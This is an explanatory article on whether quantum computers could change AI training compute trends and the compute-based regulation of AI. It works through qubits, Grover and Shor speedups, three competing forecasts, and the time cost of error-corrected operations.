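# Quantum computing hardware and its effect on AI compute trends and governance

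## What AI compute trends measure and how a quantum computer differs

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum systems such as single ions, atoms or superconducting circuits. For a few kinds of problem, it needs far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary, or "classical", computer. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on classical chips, and the computing power it uses, called "compute", has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Governments that want to regulate AI now rely on knowing how much compute went into a model, who owns the chips, and which countries can buy them. If quantum computers began to do AI work, or changed how much of it there was to do, regulators could draw the wrong conclusions from this information.

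### Training, inference and the FLOP

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers (the parameters) arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a large body of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, which measures how many of these operations a chip can perform per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

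Inference compute is the computing used to run a trained model each time someone asks a question or a software agent takes a step. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, but a popular model gives many answers.

Most of the operations in both cases come from multiplying large matrices. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of parameters, and passes the result on. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and each entry requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the table takes 200 million FLOP for every fragment of text. Training needs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters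 times the number of text fragments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Within a layer, these multiplications don't depend on one another, so thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that AI chips are designed around this parallelism. It was published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public figures on AI computing power. The chips have also gained speed by using less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little room left to shrink. A FLOP in 2026 is therefore often less precise than a FLOP in 2015, although both count equally in a plain total.

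Inference capacity depends on more than FLOP/s, because a chip must also fetch parameters from memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* illustrates the difference, reporting that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The trends and their latest figures

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000-fold over that period. Epoch AI estimates a similar growth rate since 2010, at 4.4-fold a year.

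The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and as of September 2026 its summary named no larger run. The public record almost certainly lags behind actual training. If fivefold growth has continued, the largest run of late 2026 would be several times 10^27 FLOP, but that is an extrapolation, and outsiders can estimate a run only when the developer discloses enough about it.

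Analysts measure the computing capacity of data centres in "H100-equivalents", after the chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can run at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the whole site at full speed could repeat Grok 4's training in about four days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and operators usually split a site among many jobs. Epoch AI also estimates that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

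The order at the top changes when data centers are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. The power and computing rankings can differ because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI also expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the gap between these two sites is much smaller than that.

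Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fitzgerald puts the companies' combined full-year guidance at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Fitzgerald is a commentator with a blog, but Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports the same full-year figures for Amazon (about $220 billion) and Microsoft (about $170 billion). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter and adds that most of it went on chips and server sites. Because some of the money went elsewhere, these totals overstate spending on AI by an unknown amount.

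Bigger budgets probably account for most of the growth in training compute, and better hardware for the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these give annual growth of about 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, but the proportions are probably right. Developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that once the leading laboratories use most of the existing chips, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make more.

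Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these trends to measure. It means getting the same result from fewer operations, through better network designs, data or training methods. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That range is wide, and the price also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so it is at best a rough measure of algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the improvements developers make after the main training run are equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. None of these estimates is precise, but they all indicate that a fixed quantity of FLOP yields more capability each year.

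### Why regulators use compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect compute because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity; Epoch AI finds and measures data centres partly from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. Officials can count compute in chips or operations. They can also withhold it, which is much easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines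 that the chip factories depend on.

Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. For these reasons Heim and Koessler favour it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations. But they also call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for harm. Withholding chips works imperfectly too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A quantum computer would be an unusually large change in hardware, and Sastry and colleagues list progress in hardware and algorithms among the things that could weaken the governance of AI through compute. They therefore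 want governments to review periodically which computing technologies they control.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

A classical bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both, called a superposition and written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, they can be negative or complex, and their squared magnitudes add up to 1. Measuring a qubit yields only one bit, whatever the values of a and b. The result is 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Measurement also ends the superposition, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

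A gate is a controlled operation on one or a few qubits that changes their amplitudes, much as a logic gate on a chip changes bits. A simple example is the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time. The two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1. This cancelling and adding is called interference. It does not happen with a coin, so a second toss leaves the result just as random as the first.

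The state of n qubits is described by 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so fifty qubits have about 10^15. A gate multiplies the whole list of amplitudes by a matrix in one operation. This looks like what an AI chip does, on a vastly larger scale, and it gives rise to the popular idea that a quantum computer "tries all the answers at once".

Measurement limits what a quantum computer can gain from superposition. Twenty qubits can hold a superposition of about a million candidate passwords, and a single pass through a checking circuit will mark the correct one. But measuring at that point returns one candidate at random, with about a one-in-a-million chance that it is correct, and a classical computer could do as well by guessing. To do better, a quantum algorithm has to arrange its gates so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and the amplitude of the right answer builds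 up before measurement. For most problems, nobody knows an arrangement that does this quickly.

Real qubits are also prone to errors. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, assume about one error in every thousand gates, for algorithms that use billions of gates. Without correction, a billion gates at that rate would produce a million errors. These error-prone hardware qubits are called physical qubits. Error correction spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures joint properties of the group. These measurements show where an error has occurred without revealing the data, which would destroy it. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, and a machine that can keep its logical qubits reliable through a long computation is fault-tolerant. Error correction requires much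 more hardware and makes computation much slower. A company's headline qubit count therefore means little unless it is clear whether the count refers to physical or logical qubits.

A quantum computer also has no natural FLOP count. Researchers often measure its work in Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. With enough of these gates, a quantum computer can do ordinary arithmetic, but Babbush and colleagues note that many operations that take a classical chip one clock cycle would take thousands of Toffoli gates.

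### Quadratic and exponential speedups

The case for quantum computers rests on algorithms that need fewer steps than classical ones, though the size of the reduction varies greatly. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is the standard example of a quadratic speedup. It finds one marked item among N when the only way to recognise the item is to check it. A classical computer needs N/2 checks on average. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all the items, then alternates between flipping the sign of the marked item's amplitude and reflecting all the amplitudes about their average.

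In a search over four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the sign of the marked item's amplitude changes it to −1/2, so the average of the four becomes 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about this average takes the marked one to 1 and the others to 0, so a measurement after one round returns the marked item with certainty. For larger N, the marked amplitude grows by about 2/√N in each of the early rounds, and the algorithm needs about (π/4)√N rounds in total. Beyond that point, the amplitude falls again. A search over a million items takes about 785 rounds, compared with about 500,000 classical checks on average. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor when the problem has no other structure to exploit.

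Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in remainders. To factor 15, for example, one can start with 7. When successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Half of that length is 2, and 7 to the power 2 leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, and another has to be tried. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for a classical computer to step through. A quantum computer can put all the powers into superposition and use interference to cancel every result that does not fit the cycle length. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, whereas for the best known classical methods it grows almost exponentially. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the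 difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method cannot exist, so the speedup is only over known methods.

The gap between the two kinds of speedup widens quickly as the problem grows. The last column below uses (log₂ N)³ as an example of an exponential speedup.

| Classical steps (N) | Steps with a quadratic speedup (√N) | Steps with an exponential speedup, (log₂ N)³ |
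|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1,000 | about 7,900 |
| 10^12 | 1,000,000 | about 63,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^12 | about 507,000 |

Quantum speedups are measured in steps rather than time, and a quantum step takes far longer than a classical one. An exponential speedup soon makes up for slow steps as problems grow, but a quadratic one may not do so at any size that people care about. Babbush and colleagues place factoring and the simulation of quantum systems, such as molecules, in the exponential class. The difference matters for AI because the most rigorous results for optimisation and machine learning, they write, show either a large speedup in contrived settings or a smaller one, often quadratic, across a broad range of problems.

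### How new hardware could move a compute trend

One way a quantum computer could affect AI compute trends is by replacing classical operations. When Google moved AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own, the compute figures barely changed, since both kinds of chip perform FLOP. Quantum gates are not FLOP. If a quantum computer took over part of a training run, the recorded total would fall while the model stayed just as capable, and an official who counted only AI chips would miss the quantum computer's share of the work. But direct replacement looks inefficient, because it would take thousands of Toffoli gates to replace one simple classical operation.

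New hardware could also reduce the number of operations a task needs, which would appear in the figures as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The size of the gain would depend on how much of the work the new method covered. Suppose one step accounts for a tenth of all the operations in training, and a quantum method cuts that step's operations tenfold. The whole run then needs 9% fewer operations, a saving that fivefold annual growth offsets in about three weeks. A tenfold reduction across the entire run would equal about seventeen months of growth at the present rate.

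Quantum computers could also change the demand for classical compute without running any part of an AI model. Accurate simulations of molecules could give AI developers new training data, and so a reason to buy more chips. The simulations could also reduce demand if chemists used them to answer questions they would otherwise have put to an AI model. Either effect would appear first in chip sales and data-centre budgets, and might not change the FLOP count of any single training run.

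## Three views of what quantum computers will do to AI compute

Researchers disagree about whether any of these effects will be large enough to show up in the compute figures. Some expect quantum computers to make no real difference to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) before about 2035 or 2045. Others expect the most advanced AI systems to eventually depend on quantum computation. A more cautious position, common in papers for policymakers, is that quantum machines will work alongside AI chips and affect AI mainly through better data and software.

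### No effect on deep learning for a decade or two

Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for scepticism in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*. They looked for quantum algorithms that might speed up each part of building a deep-learning model, from choosing the data to training the network, and forecast when each algorithm would be worth using. In their model, an algorithm is worth using when the problem is large enough for the saving in steps to make up for the slowness of each step, the machine has enough qubits for the problem, and the computation finishes within a month. They project past trends in superconducting hardware forward and conclude that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers will not meaningfully affect deep learning in "the coming decade or two".

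One obstacle is the cost of each operation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same money, a quantum computer performs about 10^13 times fewer operations than an AI chip, which cancels out any modest speedup. For example, developers often try many settings for a training run, and Grover's algorithm could in principle find the best one in fewer trials. But the researchers calculate that the search would have to cover about 10^24 settings before the quantum computer had an advantage. The largest such search they know of ran several hundred experiments.

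Many algorithms with larger speedups also need quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that would let a quantum computer look up many stored data items in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues think that an error-corrected QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible. They also examined a quantum method for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of AI's work. Even with a working QRAM, AI chips would still outperform that method on every problem it could finish in time.

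Finally, the most impressive speedups hold only in special cases. One proposal for training networks exponentially faster requires that most of the network's connections be missing and that its parameters change very slowly during training. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that real models will meet such conditions.

The physicist Chad Orzel reaches a similar conclusion without a forecasting model in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025). He points out that a quantum computer saves steps only on problems with the right structure. On other problems it goes through the same steps as a classical computer, but far more slowly. Orzel thinks it far from clear that AI's linear algebra is of the right kind, though people assume that AI and quantum mechanics suit each other because both involve a lot of linear algebra.

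If the sceptics are right, the growth of AI compute will depend on classical chips, money and electricity until at least the mid-2030s, and FLOP counts will capture nearly all of it. Gundlach and colleagues concede that they could be wrong in several ways. Progress in AI chips may stall in the 2030s, which would let quantum computers catch up, although optical or brain-inspired chips might then take over. Their model also leaves out variational algorithms, in which a classical computer repeatedly adjusts the settings of a short quantum circuit, because nobody has a reliable formula for how long these take. Such algorithms can run on today's error-prone machines, but careful tests have so far found little or no advantage. Most importantly, they concede that large fault-tolerant machines might help researchers discover algorithms that nobody can foresee now.

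### Advanced AI will draw on quantum computation

In the *Daedalus* essay *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) expect quantum computing and AI to merge. Maria Spiropulu is a Caltech physicist who cofounded a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so both have a stake in the outcome. They define Quantum AI as artificial intelligence "with access to quantum computational resources". This broad definition covers both an AI system that uses a quantum computer for an occasional task and one that does most of its work on quantum hardware.

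They begin with tasks that classical AI apparently cannot learn, however many chips it uses. Their example is factoring a 2,048-bit number, which they estimate would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. An AI system that could use a quantum computer for this would gain an ability that more training could not provide. They then look for similar gains elsewhere.

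Optimisation means finding the best of a huge number of combinations, as in scheduling or engineering design. Spiropulu and Neven write that a quantum computer can reach a solution of a given quality in quadratically fewer steps for many kinds of problem, and in exponentially fewer for some. Training a neural network is an optimisation problem, so they list faster training among the possible benefits. However, they caution in their table of algorithms that researchers have established speedups beyond quadratic only for very specific optimisation problems.

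Spiropulu and Neven argue for simulation because AI models lack good training data in some fields. AI models of chemistry learn from calculated examples and cannot be more accurate than those examples, and classical computers struggle with molecules whose electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate more accurate examples for these molecules. Spiropulu and Neven also describe the plasma in a fusion experiment just before ignition, where conditions resemble those in Jupiter's core and last a few billionths of a second at most. They estimate that one second of measurements would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could supply the data by simulating the plasma instead. In cases like these, the AI model would still train on ordinary chips.

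Sampling matters because a generative model produces an image or text by drawing from a probability distribution it has learned. Qubits can represent some distributions that classical computers cannot, so a quantum model might produce better samples. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a practical benefit for images or video. Some of Neven's colleagues at Google apply a stricter standard. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025) argues that samples are useful only if someone can check their quality. It dismisses the random-circuit experiments that first showed a quantum computer outperforming classical ones because they fail this test.

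The evidence is firmer for learning from quantum data. An ordinary sensor measures a quantum state and so destroys much of the information in it. If the sensor passed the state to a quantum computer unmeasured, the computer could learn some of the state's properties from exponentially fewer examples. Researchers from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere proved this in 2022 and demonstrated it on an error-prone processor. Engineers still have to find a practical way to move quantum states from sensors to processors. Gundlach and colleagues accept the result but doubt that it will help with language or images, which are classical data.

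The essay's discussion of training compute bears most directly on compute trends. Suppose a developer has n training examples and, as is common, makes the number of parameters proportional to n. By the usual rule of thumb, ignoring its constant factor, training for t passes over the data takes about t × n² steps. For certain wide and deep networks, a quantum algorithm would load the data into QRAM once, in about n steps, and then need only about log n steps per pass, for a total of n + t × log n. With a trillion examples and a single pass, the number of steps would fall from 10^24 to about 10^12.

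Neven published this algorithm with Alexander Zlokapa and Seth Lloyd in 2021. Gundlach and colleagues, who also assess it, note that its inventors checked its conditions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but they are unsure whether it would work on machine-learning problems in general. As far as Gundlach and colleagues know, it also returns a trained network's answers without the trained parameters, so the developer would have no model to copy and run on ordinary chips. If each loading step took 10^13 times the resources of a classical operation, loading a trillion examples would take the resources of 10^25 classical operations, more than the training it was meant to replace. This comparison is rough because both formulas leave out constant factors, but it suggests that the saving would have to come from reusing the loaded data to train many models. Spiropulu and Neven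 have such reuse in mind, but say that nobody yet knows how to build a fast, error-corrected QRAM at an acceptable cost. They also point to methods that avoid QRAM, such as quantum oracle sketching, which saves memory rather than time and is described in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026).

Their last argument comes from physics. Information always has a physical form, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. Quantum operations are among the most powerful known to be physically possible, and Spiropulu and Neven infer that the most advanced AI will eventually use them. They predict that this will happen by the time AI is a hundred years old, which is the mid-2050s counting from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. For compute trends, they expect quantum resources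 to "one day curb the steeply rising costs" of training large networks. The argument from physics gives a reason to think that the best AI systems will have a quantum computer available, but it only weakly supports the forecast about costs, because an operation can be possible and still be too expensive for routine work.

### Whether useful algorithms will follow the hardware

Much of this optimism depends on algorithms that nobody has found or tested. Spiropulu and Neven reply that neural networks were once in the same position. Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. Work on backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, began in the 1970s, and researchers recognised its importance in the mid-1980s. Neural networks became dominant only when graphics processors (GPUs) and large datasets arrived, although the basic algorithms had changed little.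 Researchers learned what worked by trying it, and theorists still cannot fully explain why it works. Quantum versions now exist for most machine-learning methods, but nobody can test them on problems of a useful size without larger machines.

Other researchers, including some with more modest expectations, find this argument reasonable. Babbush, King and colleagues add two classical examples, the simplex method for optimisation and the Metropolis algorithm for random sampling. Theory didn't predict well how either would perform, and people found out by running them at scale. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) likewise treats the value of quantum deep learning as a question for experiments on real hardware to settle. Classical simulation is a poor substitute, because the list of amplitudes soon becomes too long to handle.

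The comparison with GPUs has weaknesses, though. GPUs made the operations of an existing method cheaper, whereas each operation on a quantum computer costs more, so a new quantum algorithm has to save enough steps, or give good enough results, to make up for the higher cost. Neural networks were also useful on a small scale before GPUs, and banks used them to read cheques in the 1990s. Small quantum networks have no such record, and the benchmark studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite found no advantage for many of them. Larger ones may be harder to train because of "barren plateaus", regions where almost any change to the settings has too little effect to show which changes help. Finally, a list of methods that succeeded is a poor guide to the odds of success because it leaves out the ones that failed once the hardware arrived.

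The argument is a good reason to be unsure about the long run. But it includes no date or estimate of the gain, and the proposed experiments cannot begin until large quantum computers exist.

### Quantum machines beside AI chips

*How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* is a post on the OECD's AI website, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. They expect quantum computers to coexist with today's AI systems and take on the particular problems that classical machines handle badly. They see three bottlenecks for quantum machine learning: moving classical data in and out is slow, nobody has shown a clear gain over well-tuned classical methods, and it is hard to say what hardware would be needed. They report that, for these reasons, experts do not expect widespread commercial use within the next decade.

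In *Policy considerations at the intersection of Quantum Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Mohan describes how quantum and classical computers might coexist. Supercomputing centres would add quantum processors as accelerators, much as they added GPUs. The classical machines would prepare the data, compile the circuits and process the results, and the quantum processor would run only the hardest subroutines. Mohan thinks quantum computers will be most practical for problems that need a lot of computing but little data. Training a language model doesn't fit that description, because it uses a lot of data.

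Mohan's main example is an experiment that joined a classical supercomputer of 6,400 nodes to a 77-qubit processor to study nitrogen molecules and clusters of iron and sulphur. She treats it as evidence that such combinations can deliver a practical quantum advantage in chemistry. Babbush, King and colleagues apply a stricter standard, and wrote in December 2025 that no quantum application had yet shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. Either way, the experiment used a very large classical computer. If future hybrid machines keep these proportions, each new quantum processor will add to the demand for classical computing.

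Both papers also describe indirect effects, such as new training data from quantum sensors and simulations, and the use of AI to calibrate quantum hardware. Another indirect effect does not require a quantum computer. Companies now compress language models with tensor networks, which are mathematical tools that physicists developed to simulate quantum systems. The OECD post mentions research in which this compression cut memory and computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100, often with only a modest loss of accuracy. Such a gain would appear in the compute figures as ordinary algorithmic efficiency.

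On this view, classical AI compute keeps growing and quantum technology changes the demand for it at the margin. The OECD paper describes lower energy use as a hope, and adds that nobody has demonstrated it at scale. This is probably the safest of the forecasts, partly because neither paper estimates the size of the overall effect on AI compute, and almost any outcome short of full replacement would count as coexistence.

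### Google's own warning about quadratic speedups

Neven also co-wrote the standard warning against expecting too much from quantum computers. In that 2021 paper, Babbush, Neven and other Google researchers concluded that quadratic speedups would give no practical advantage on early fault-tolerant machines unless error correction improved greatly. In one of their examples, an optimisation problem, classical computers can get a million-fold speedup by working in parallel. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would have to run for 880,000 years to break even. With a quartic speedup, which cuts N steps to about the fourth root of N, it would break even after about five hours.

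The warning and the essay are compatible on most points. The 2021 paper covers small speedups on the first few generations of machines, and it makes an exception for exponential speedups. The essay looks ahead about thirty years and relies mainly on larger speedups. Its table lists long running times as a drawback of Grover's algorithm. Babbush, King and colleagues take both positions in one paper. They expect that a practical advantage within the next two decades will probably require more than a quadratic speedup, but they also think some good quantum methods may not be discovered until the hardware improves.

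The sources differ somewhat on how much researchers have already established. Spiropulu and Neven argue that a quantum computer would make an AI system more valuable partly because of quadratic speedups in optimisation, but according to the 2021 calculations those speedups would bring no benefit on early machines. They also list an exponential speedup for HHL, an algorithm for solving large systems of linear equations (named after its inventors, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd). Babbush, King and colleagues observe that the original HHL paper has more than 4,000 citations, yet they know of no paper that identifies a promising real-world use with more than a quadratic speedup. The fast training algorithm in Spiropulu and Neven's essay relies on HHL, so this doubt extends to the essay's most important claim about compute.

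### Where the views part

The forecast by Gundlach and colleagues depends heavily on how long each operation takes, which the essay hardly considers, since it mostly counts steps. When they varied the assumptions in their model, faster growth in the number of qubits barely changed the forecast dates, because running time limited most of the algorithms before the number of qubits did. Faster gates noticeably improved the prospects for matrix multiplication. An announcement of a machine with many more qubits is therefore weak evidence against their forecast, and a large increase in the speed of error-corrected gates would be much stronger evidence.

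The views also differ on which speedups exist for the work that AI developers actually do. This matters because a big enough speedup would make the cost of each operation unimportant. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy algorithms with a quantum advantage in scaling and consider many of them useful for AI. Gundlach and colleagues looked for algorithms that fit the steps of deep learning and found a serious obstacle in every case. A dozen more speedups for specialised mathematical problems would not change their conclusion, but an exponential speedup for a step that takes up most of a training run might, if its conditions held for real models.

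Proponents of all three views accept that loading classical data is a bottleneck. Spiropulu and Neven expect engineers to overcome it with QRAM or find a way around it, while Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that a practical QRAM is possible. Mohan avoids the problem by focusing on tasks that involve little data.

The views are closest on timing. The sceptical forecast runs to between 2035 and 2045, the OECD paper covers only the next ten years, and Spiropulu and Neven's prediction is for the 2050s. All three could be right if quantum simulations supply some training data in the 2030s and quantum computers take over parts of the AI computation itself twenty years later. None of these forecasts gives governments reason to expect quantum computing's direct effect on training to change the compute figures much before the mid-2030s.

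## How much slower an error-corrected quantum operation is

A quantum algorithm that needs fewer steps than a classical one can still be slower if each step takes much longer. On the fastest quantum hardware, physical operations take tens or hundreds of nanoseconds. The error-corrected operations built from them take tens or hundreds of microseconds, and error correction accounts for most of the difference.

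### Repeated checks, decoding and code distance

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so a simple quantum code instead stores the qubit a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ in three qubits as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The machine measures only whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third do. If noise flips the first qubit, the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees. That pattern identifies the faulty qubit but carries no information about a or b.

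Noise can also change a sign, turning a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|0⟩ − b|1⟩, and catching this takes a second kind of check. Most resource estimates assume the surface code, which combines both kinds of check on a square grid. About half of the physical qubits hold the data. The rest sit between them, and each one checks up to four neighbours. The machine repeats all the checks throughout the computation, and each pass is called a cycle. A classical program called a decoder compares the results of successive cycles and works out which errors most probably caused them. Because the checks can also give wrong results, the decoder needs results from many cycles before the machine can rely on a logical operation.

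The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the encoded data without triggering any check. A surface-code qubit of distance d takes about 2d² physical qubits, or 1,922 at distance 31. Increasing the distance adds more places for errors to occur, so it lowers the encoded qubit's error rate only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, which for the surface code is around 1% or a little less.

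A logical qubit's failure rate rises steeply with the physical error rate. Su, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs*, approximate the probability of failure in each cycle as 0.1 × (p/0.57%)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and d is the code distance. With p at 0.1% and d at 31, this is about 8 × 10^-14, so at a million cycles a second the qubit would fail about once in five months. With p at 0.3%, it would fail 3^16 (about 43 million) times as often, or roughly every 0.3 seconds.

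### Why a Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds

The surface code can perform some logical gates with little overhead. These include the Hadamard gate and the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, and they belong to a family called Clifford gates. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs at least one gate from outside the family, usually the Toffoli gate or a simpler one-qubit gate called the T gate. Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in 2009 that no error-correcting code can perform a complete set of gates by the simplest safe method, which is to act on each physical qubit separately.

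Surface-code machines would therefore perform the Toffoli gate indirectly. The machine first prepares three logical qubits in a "CCZ state", which already contains the effect of the difficult gate. It connects them to the data qubits with Clifford gates, measures them, and applies corrections that depend on the results. This uses up the state, so every Toffoli gate needs a fresh one. Newly made states of this kind, known as magic states, are too noisy to use. A "factory" on the chip distils them by combining several noisy states, testing them, discarding batches that fail, and outputting a smaller number of good ones.

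Babbush and colleagues (2021) assume the best factory design of the time, which takes 5.5 × d cycles to produce a CCZ state, where d is the code distance. They set d to about 30, which suits an algorithm with billions of gates, and assume each cycle takes 1 microsecond, including decoding. A Toffoli gate then takes 5.5 × 30 × 1 = 165 microseconds, which they round to 170. A 3 GHz processor goes through about half a million clock cycles in that time. The factory occupies about 130,000 physical qubits.

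Some of the same researchers now use 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, about one-eleventh of the 2021 figure. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) assume that the machine makes magic states fast enough not to delay the computation. The time per gate then depends on the reaction time, which is how long the control system takes to measure a qubit, decode the result and choose the next operation. They assume a reaction time of 10 microseconds and add 50%.

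Su and colleagues are less optimistic about the control system. They say most estimation tools ignore the decoding delay, which is usually much longer than a single operation. Including this delay and assuming a physical error rate of 0.3%, based on current experiments, they find that one logical T gate takes 2,247 to 3,741 cycles at code distances of 27 to 31. At a microsecond per cycle, that is 2 to 4 milliseconds before any distillation, and the gate would still fail 2 to 5% of the time. Better circuit designs can hide part of the delay, but the 15-microsecond figure still depends on lower error rates than most large chips achieve and on a decoder that can keep up.

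### How long a quantum computer must run to break even

Suppose a quantum algorithm has to run some basic routine M times, and the classical algorithm has to run its own version M^k times. The exponent k is the degree of the speedup: 2 for quadratic, 3 for cubic and 4 for quartic. If one run takes a time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on the classical one, the total times are M × t_Q and M^k × t_C. They are equal when M = (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(k−1)), so the break-even time is

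T* = t_Q × (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(k−1)).

If the classical computer runs S times faster by dividing the work among many processors, t_C becomes t_C/S, and the formula for a quadratic speedup becomes T* = S × t_Q²/t_C.

Babbush and colleagues begin with an example that favours the quantum computer. Its routine needs only 100 Toffoli gates, which take 17 milliseconds, and they assume that a classical processor needs a full clock cycle to match each gate, or 33 nanoseconds in all. The quantum routine is therefore about 515,000 times slower, and multiplying that ratio by 17 milliseconds gives a break-even time of 2.4 hours. That figure assumes a single classical core, but an error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores just for decoding. If 3,000 of those cores worked on the problem instead, the break-even time would be about ten months, which they round to a year.

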